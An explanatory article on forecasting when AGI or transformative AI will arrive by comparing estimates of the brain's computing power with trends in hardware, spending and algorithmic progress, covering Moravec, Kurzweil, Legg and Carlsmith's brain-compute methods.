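# Forecasting AGI from brain comparisons and from compute trends

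## What the forecasts compare and how the arithmetic works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. One way to forecast when it will arrive is to estimate how much computation it would need. Since the 1970s, some forecasters have estimated how much computation the human brain performs and looked for the year in which affordable computers would perform as much. Later forecasters still estimated the computation required, but some let the requirement fall as methods improve, and some stopped basing it on the brain. A forecast of when AGI or something of similar importance will arrive is called a timeline, and it is usually a probability distribution over years.

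Most of these forecasts compare the computation AGI would require with the computation its builders can get. The size of the gap and how fast it closes determine the predicted date.

### AGI and transformative AI

Writers on AGI agree on the general idea but differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on the kinds of cognitive test that people take, with 100% as AGI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* only for AI that can take over the great majority of non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a project lasts months. Matching experts may well take more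 computation than matching the median person, so two forecasters can agree on every hardware trend and still predict different years for AGI.

Some forecasts have a different target, transformative AI (TAI). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term for its planning, and Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines TAI by its effect and leaves open which human abilities it has. Open Philanthropy later explained that most readers had pictured too small a change. On the measures of human well-being it charted, the Industrial Revolution made a much larger difference than the Black Death or the two world wars.

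A forecast date can be right for TAI and wrong for AGI, or the reverse. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technological progress speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but still cannot do most office jobs. (The research part of this example is Karnofsky's.) TAI would then have arrived by 2040, but AGI would not. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might instead be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, in which case AGI would arrive without TAI.

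The definition of TAI's arrival is also somewhat loose. Open Philanthropy noted that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. If TAI arrives when its eventual effects become more or less guaranteed, it may arrive decades before the visible upheaval.

### Counting computation

"Compute" is shorthand for computational resources, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total number of operations, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Confusing the two units can make an estimate badly wrong. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so the total computation of a brain up to that age, in FLOP, is about a billion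 times its rate in FLOP/s.

AI systems use compute at two stages. Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a long run on a large body of data. The total compute they use for this, measured in FLOP, is the training compute. The finished model then uses compute whenever it works, and the rate, measured in FLOP/s, is its running compute (also called inference compute). Forecasters can compare the brain with either. The brain's operations per second are a natural guess at the running compute of a human-level system, and the brain's operations over a whole upbringing are a possible guess at its training compute. More of one kind of compute can partly make up for less of the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a finished model computes for longer before it answers and does better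 on hard problems in mathematics and science.

The same report puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude above 10²⁴. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, shows that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown 5x a year since 2020. The dashboard also expresses this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as a rise of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

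### Why available compute grows and required compute falls

Strictly, Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but in this debate people use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades, and Epoch AI finds almost the same rate, 1.49x a year, for AI chips since 2023.

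That is far short of 5x, and rising spending accounts for the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year, and 1.49 × 3.5 is about 5.2. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets and one quarter from cheaper computation. A forecast of "available compute" therefore needs to specify the buyer. Available compute grows about 1.5x a year for someone with a fixed sum to spend on a computer, but it has lately grown about 5x a year for the best-funded AI developers.

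The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance also falls over time. This fall is called algorithmic progress, though better training data contributes to it too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe stays the same and only the amount of compute changes, so they could isolate the effect of compute, which was about 0.39 points on their scale for every tenfold increase. Frontier models, however, gained about 0.30 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as increasing compute by roughly three quarters of an order of magnitude, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a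 year.

That 6x is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50x a year, depending on the Llama family. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys published estimates ranging from 1.1x to 300x and gives its own best guess as 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

The compute needed to run a model follows a similar trend, though the evidence comes mostly from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of that drop, so a forecaster who attributed the whole drop to algorithmic progress and then added the trend in chip prices would count the cheaper hardware twice.

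Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If a developer trains with 5 times as much compute as last year, and better methods make each operation worth 3 of last year's, effective compute has grown 15x. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual gains of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms to get 11.25x, then round down to 10x a year, which they call conservative.

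### The crossing formula

Let A0 be the compute available now, and R0 the compute that AGI would require with present methods. Both must be of the same kind, two totals in FLOP or two rates in FLOP/s. Available compute grows by a factor g each year, and the requirement falls by a factor k each year. After t years the first stands at A0 × gᵗ and the second at R0 / kᵗ. They meet when (g × k)ᵗ = R0/A0, and taking logarithms gives the date:

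t = ln(R0/A0) / (ln g + ln k)

Effective compute rearranges the same calculation. The requirement stays at R0, effective compute grows by g × k a year, and the date does not change.

If AGI needs 10⁶ times the compute now available, the numerator is the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8. With combined growth of 2x a year, the denominator is 0.69 and the gap closes in about 20 years. At 10x a year, the denominator is 2.3 and the gap closes in 6 years. If the estimate of R0 was ten times too low, the numerator rises by 2.3, which adds 3.3 years at 2x growth and 1 year at 10x.

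| Combined rate (g × k) | What could produce it | A millionfold gap closes in | A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | Cheaper hardware alone | 34 years | 5.7 years |
| 2x a year | Cheaper hardware and slow algorithmic progress | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| 4x a year | Cheaper hardware and algorithms improving nearly 3x a year, on a fixed budget | 10 years | 1.7 years |
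| 10x a year | The rounded estimate of Genewein and colleagues | 6 years | 1 year |
| 50x a year | Training compute at 5x and algorithms at 10x, Epoch AI's figures | 3.5 years | 0.6 years |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the crossing date by the number of years in the last column, whether the crossing is near or far off. But forecasters can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. If the requirement is uncertain by six orders of magnitude, the possible dates span 6 years at the 10x rate and 20 years at the 2x rate.

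Errors in the growth rates g and k, by contrast, change the forecast more when the gap is wider. If training compute grows 5x a year, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress give combined rates of 10x and 250x a year. A millionfold gap then closes in 6 years at the lower rate or 2.5 at the higher, and a trillionfold gap in 12 years or 5.

The formula also treats g and k as constants, but neither is constant. Spending cannot grow 3.5x a year for long. Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. Ten more years of 3.5x growth would raise that to about $138 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to break down an earlier estimate that models became roughly 22,000 times more efficient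 between 2012 and 2023. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain that the paper could trace came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. In the experiments behind this finding, the Transformer, the network design that current language models use, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the experiments stopped, a slowdown in g would also reduce k.

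The variable t is the year when enough compute becomes available. Concluding that AGI arrives that year requires a further step. When the estimate of the requirement comes from the brain, that step is the crossing argument. A more cautious reading treats the crossing as a soft upper bound, meaning that AGI will probably arrive by then. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route, and someone may first find another that needs less compute.

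### Four ways of using the formula

The oldest approach takes R0 from the brain and holds it fixed by setting k to 1, so the forecast date depends only on the price of hardware and the size of the budget. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, also starts from biology, but it allows the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) to fall over time. A biological anchor is a quantity, such as the brain's lifetime computation, used as a guess at that compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, then projected algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending separately.

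Other models include the effect of AI on research. Once AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, k rises as they get better, and g may rise too if they also improve chips. The rates then depend on the progress being forecast, so the simple formula no longer gives the date, and modellers usually simulate the process step by step.

The remaining approach does not use R0. Forecasters take a measure of what AI systems can do, such as METR's time horizon (the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate), and extend its trend to a level they equate with AGI. These forecasts still depend on compute, but implicitly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so anyone who extends the time-horizon trend is also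 assuming that the compute trend will continue.

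## The case for dating AGI by when computers match the brain

The crossing argument began in computer vision. In the early 1970s Hans Moravec wrote programs at Stanford that judged distance from pairs of camera images, but the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to run them in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled concluding that computers were even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. He thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

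Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put computers of the time at about a million times less powerful than the human brain. Assuming that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, he estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second, each to an image of a million points. The PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also compared the rates at which the brain and the computer change state. If each of 40 billion neurons can fire or stay silent every thousandth of a second, the brain generates 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. The PDP-10 generated at most about 10⁷, which again put the factor in the millions.

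### The retina calculation

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a more careful conversion between nerve tissue and computing. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its circuits well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998) set out the steps in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

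10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). For estimates this coarse, an instruction is roughly comparable to one FLOP.

The harder step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ instructions per second, which implies that he multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10,000. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴, because the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

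*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) collects objections from the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and others, along with Moravec's replies. Sandberg thought the retina and the brain were too different to compare by volume. By number of neurons, he said, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. That would lower Moravec's estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³, although Sandberg wrote that it made Moravec's figure too small. He also made a rough estimate of 10¹⁶ from the wiring of the cortex, based on 10¹⁴ links between small columns of neurons, with each link carrying about 100 signals a second.

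Moravec replied that tissue requires materials and energy in proportion to its volume, and that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. Brains should therefore maximize computation per cubic centimetre rather than per neuron. He conceded that the retina might mislead in either direction, since the need to be thin and transparent may have made its circuits unusually compact or ruled out better designs. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the scaling a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

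Even if the scaling is right, Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second is an estimate for very efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, not for a simulation of every neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. The retina calculation could use efficient programs because vision researchers had already written them. Nobody had written them for most of the brain, so the estimate assumes that someone will.

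Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. A general-purpose computer would have needed 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of that estimate, to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth might have sounded plausible too, so the check constrains the estimate only loosely.

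### Moravec's dates for supercomputers and for cheap machines

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, but his dates moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay for the computer. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, but he thought a supercomputer might be powerful enough in about 20 years, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories made. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him, and he began to ask when an ordinary researcher could afford a powerful enough computer.

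| Forecast made | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date it matches the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976–78 | A million PDP-10s, or roughly 10¹² | A $1 million computer | Within about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | Roughly 10¹² | A supercomputer, given an effort like the weapons laboratories' | About 2000 |
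| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The largest supercomputers | By about 2008 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

(In his 2004 account, Moravec remembered the 1988 forecast for cheap machines as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

The gap of about 20 years between when supercomputers and personal computers match the brain greatly affects how one scores Moravec's forecast. In 1998 he wrote that the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain within a decade, but he did not expect them to produce AGI. He argued that their owners would not waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any human can do, when they could use it for physics problems that nothing else could solve. Human-like machines would make economic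 sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and human-level abilities to come later, though people sometimes summarise the book as predicting AGI by 2010. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) used the same estimate of 10¹³ calculations per second and forecast simple general-purpose robots for 2000–2010, robots that learn by reward and punishment for 2010–2020, robots that rehearse tasks in simulation for 2020–2030, and robots with most human abilities for 2030–2040. In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the last human strengths, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half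 century.

### Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts

Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2023. The later date relied on hardware built for neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept the 2023 date. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

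Kurzweil called hardware on this scale "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. Software was also needed, and he found scanning the brain and copying its design the most compelling way to get it. He therefore dated human-level AI to 2029, six years after he expected the hardware to be cheap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that his 2005 book predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that it can pass for a person in conversation. In remarks on *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that follows his forecasts, he says he used data on the price of computation in 1999 to predict human-level intelligence by 2029.

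Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, fits only loosely in this group, though later writers often place him there. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and expected about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020, but he did not compare this with an estimate for the brain. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More compute would still help, because it makes the search for algorithms easier and lets less efficient ones succeed.

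Legg's optimism about algorithms came from neuroscience. Researchers had found that the brain learns from reward much as some machine-learning programs do, and he guessed that within ten years neural networks and related methods could fill the role of the cortex. For a decade he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now kept 2025 as the most likely year, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how he could justify so narrow a range when people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked mostly gave similar dates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased.

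Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now sees even odds of having, by 2028, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

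### Why hardware might set the date

Moravec's main evidence was the history of his own field. Between 1960 and 1990 computing became far cheaper, but AI groups multiplied and bought less expensive machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS and progress was disappointing. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. Computer vision had also improved as computing power increased. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. In chess, where sponsors had paid for powerful machines throughout, performance improved for forty years while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold.

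Hanson pointed out that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields that many AI researchers avoided because they thought processing speed was the limit there. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and results in such fields should not be expected to follow hardware. He also asked whose hardware was supposed to matter. If the typical researcher's computer determines how fast AI progresses, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

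Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous machines, but he thought that under existing conditions computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He illustrated this with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and AGI needs 10⁸ MIPS. The cost of computing halves every year, so an ordinary workstation reaches that power in year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and doubles the power of everyone else's computer, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers left, it is ready in year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries that the 1,000 would have made, and Moravec doubted that they could.

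Hanson replied that the model still lacked the number of trials AGI would take, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers, and this is their real disagreement. In Moravec's main scenario, AGI arrives at the same time as the hardware only because he assumes that 1,000 people finish the discoveries in exactly the 20 years the hardware takes. If they needed 40 years, his model would put AGI at year 40.

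Moravec appealed to evolution to argue that the discoveries would not take so long. The brain proves that matter can be arranged to think, and it arose through blind trial and error. In his exchange with Hanson, he estimated that this took no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and he thought engineers had already made much of the same progress. Moravec had also noted in the 1970s that intelligence evolved more than once. The octopus solves problems with a brain that evolved independently of ours, and birds use other brain regions for what mammals do with the cortex. If such different lineages developed similar abilities, intelligence is probably not an evolutionary fluke.

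He compared AI to flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled until they had engines with enough power for their weight. They could then get a clumsy aeroplane into the air and improve it by experience. He argued that with more computing power, AI researchers could likewise try inefficient programs, compare them and refine the best ones.

The comparison with biology also assumes that engineers can come reasonably close to nature's efficiency, and Moravec had some evidence that they could. He compared the energy that neurons and electronic switches use per bit with the thermodynamic minimum. A standard switch of the 1970s was about 100 times less efficient than a neuron, but the best semiconductor designs were level with neurons. A complete PDP-10, however, was about ten billion times less efficient than a brain. Moravec attributed much of this gap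 to the way a general-purpose computer is organised. The forecast depends on the efficiency of the whole machine rather than that of its components.

Exponential growth makes forecast dates less sensitive to mistakes of this kind. In a discussion published in 2000, Kurzweil reckoned that a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift his dates by only nine years, and a millionfold error by 17. Those figures are right only if computing per dollar more than doubles every year. At the long-run rate of 1.5x a year, the same errors would shift the dates by about twice as many years. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ and Kurzweil's of 2 × 10¹⁶ differ by a factor of 2,000, which at that rate comes to nearly 19 years. That may be tolerable in a forecast looking half a century ahead, but it is too much for predicting whether AGI will arrive this decade or the next.

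### What happened when the hardware arrived

The supercomputers arrived on schedule or early. Moravec reported that several could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s. *Mind Children* had predicted a machine that fast for $10 million before 2010. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. IBM's Roadrunner reached about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, ten times Moravec's revised estimate for the brain.

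Desktop machines also reached the 1988 figure early, at least for one kind of work. At the end of 2009, Legg noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ FLOP/s. The cards reach that speed only when multiplying matrices, so they don't match the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind, and such a PC would probably have cost more than $1,000. Still, neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and Moravec had not expected a cheap computer to reach 10¹³ until 2020 or 2030.

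*Mind Children* forecast hardware very well for a book published in 1988, but AGI did not follow. Anyone who expected AGI as soon as a computer reached Moravec's 10¹³ would have expected it by the early 2000s and been wrong by more than two decades. Raising the estimate to 10¹⁴ does not help much, because supercomputers had passed that too by 2008.

Moravec had said that nobody would use supercomputers for AI, and in 2004 he noted that they were not available for robotics. The computers on the robot vehicles he was then helping to develop did about 10⁹ operations a second, equivalent to a guppy's brain on his scale. This is a fair defence of Moravec, who never claimed that AGI would appear as soon as any sufficiently fast computer existed. The defence is weaker for the years after 2009, when a researcher could have 10¹³ FLOP/s in a desktop computer, at least for neural networks.

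The later forecasts could still prove right. Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed without AGI, but his range runs to 2036. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still ahead, as is the decade from 2030, when Moravec expected robots with most human abilities. If AGI comes around 2030, all three men will have made remarkably good forecasts. AGI's arrival then would be weaker evidence for the crossing argument, because supercomputers would have reached Moravec's 10¹³ more than a quarter of a century earlier, and the argument's defenders would have to explain the delay.

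They could say that the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, as Kurzweil's and Sandberg's figures suggest. Or they could point out that Moravec, in his 1998 paper, expected manufacturers to train robots on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results into every robot. If a human-level robot needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, then at that ratio its makers would need a computer capable of 10¹⁷ operations a second to train it, and Moravec gave no date for that computer.

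## How much computation the brain does

Joseph Carlsmith investigated for Open Philanthropy how well the evidence supports estimates of the brain's computing power such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

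Those two figures are a million times apart. Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and he found no consensus among neuroscientists.

### Three quantities that people call "brain compute"

Estimates disagree partly because people are estimating different things. Some estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's biology closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Others estimate the least computation that any method would need to do the brain's tasks. The most relevant quantity for timelines is how much computation the first AI able to do those tasks will use, which depends on the methods its builders happen to find.

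Simulating a system's parts can take far more computation than the system itself performs. Carlsmith imagines someone who does not understand Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, and estimates its computing power by counting its parts. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴. Simulating the transistors would take 200,000 times as much computation as the chip delivers, and simulating the brain's cells might be wasteful in the same way.

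The first AI to match the brain will probably use more computation than the theoretical minimum, since its builders are unlikely to find the most efficient program at first. It could use more or less than a brain simulation, because its builders may find shortcuts that evolution missed or fail to find some that the brain uses.

Carlsmith looked for an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain, which is easier to estimate than any of these. He compares the task to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. You can count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

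### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.

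Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but on average they fire much less. AI Impacts' best guess is 0.1 to 2 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes are expensive. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The count is then:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

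AI Impacts' upper rate would raise the top of this range to 2 × 10¹⁵.

The number of FLOP per event is an assumption. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOP, which covers an estimated 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time and leaves room for other complications. Multiplying the number of events per second by 1 to 100 FLOP gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

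Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second falls inside Carlsmith's range, but partly by luck. Kurzweil assumes 200 calculations a second per connection, which is far too many if synapses receive at most about one spike a second. Carlsmith's range reaches that high because he allows for more synapses and more computation per spike.

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends heavily on how much detail the model includes:

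- A simple threshold function of the kind used in artificial neural networks, computed every hundredth of a second, comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- A neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane, needs about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's tasks require.

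The estimate also has to include learning, because brains learn new tasks. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent activity take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the compute needed to run one. Carlsmith again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse. He adds nothing substantial for chemical signals that diffuse between cells or for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of the diffusing signals are slow and imprecise, and glia are about as numerous as neurons but use much less energy.

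The ranges for synapses, firing and learning nearly coincide, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Carlsmith began with one FLOP per spike at a synapse, allowed up to 100 times more as a margin, and noted which models the result would cover.

### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Moravec's retina calculation is an example of the functional method, which estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up from a part that machines can already imitate. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Scaling up two of them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, much higher than Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

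Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, a classifier as reliable as a person would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and would do what 1% of the visual cortex does. That 1% contains 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His low and high cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The result depends almost entirely on two guesses, the fraction of the visual cortex that the classifier matches and the allowance for human reliability. Carlsmith admits that he more or less invented the largest allowance, a factor of 1,000.

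The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP erases at least 8 bits, so a computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could do at most about 10²¹ FLOPs a second.

This does not strictly cap the computation needed to match the brain, because in principle a computer can do complicated work while erasing very few bits. The more persuasive argument is that there is no sign that brain tissue is this efficient. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain does less than one FLOP's worth of useful work for each multiple of that minimum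 energy it uses, though not all agreed. His view that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be necessary rests largely on this reasoning.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts (2015) treated the brain as a network in which every spike at a synapse crosses one link, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ crossings a second. A handful of supercomputers had some 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power for each crossing per second. If brains have the same ratio, they perform 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do. Carlsmith compared rough figures for the brain's internal traffic with those of a V100 chip. The chip moved data at least ten times as fast, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. These two versions of the method disagree by a factor of 100 or more, so the method does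 little to narrow the range of estimates.

### What could move the estimate

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, may do much of the neuron's computing. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. This took a seven-layer network using about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith thinks is likely to be needed. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

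The seven-layer network may be larger than necessary. Its makers thought a smaller one would probably suffice, and it predicted individual spikes and voltages with a precision that the brain's tasks may not require. The shape of dendrites also suggests that their branches may add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body does the same with their outputs, the total rises only to 1,120. But this comparison assumes a model that updates every input at every time step. If a model handles synapses only when spikes arrive but must recompute hundreds of branches every millisecond, the branches could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

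Carlsmith's range also depends on how rarely neurons fire, because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. If neurons fired 10 times a second on average, a rate Carlsmith thinks is possible but too high, the top of his range would be ten times higher.

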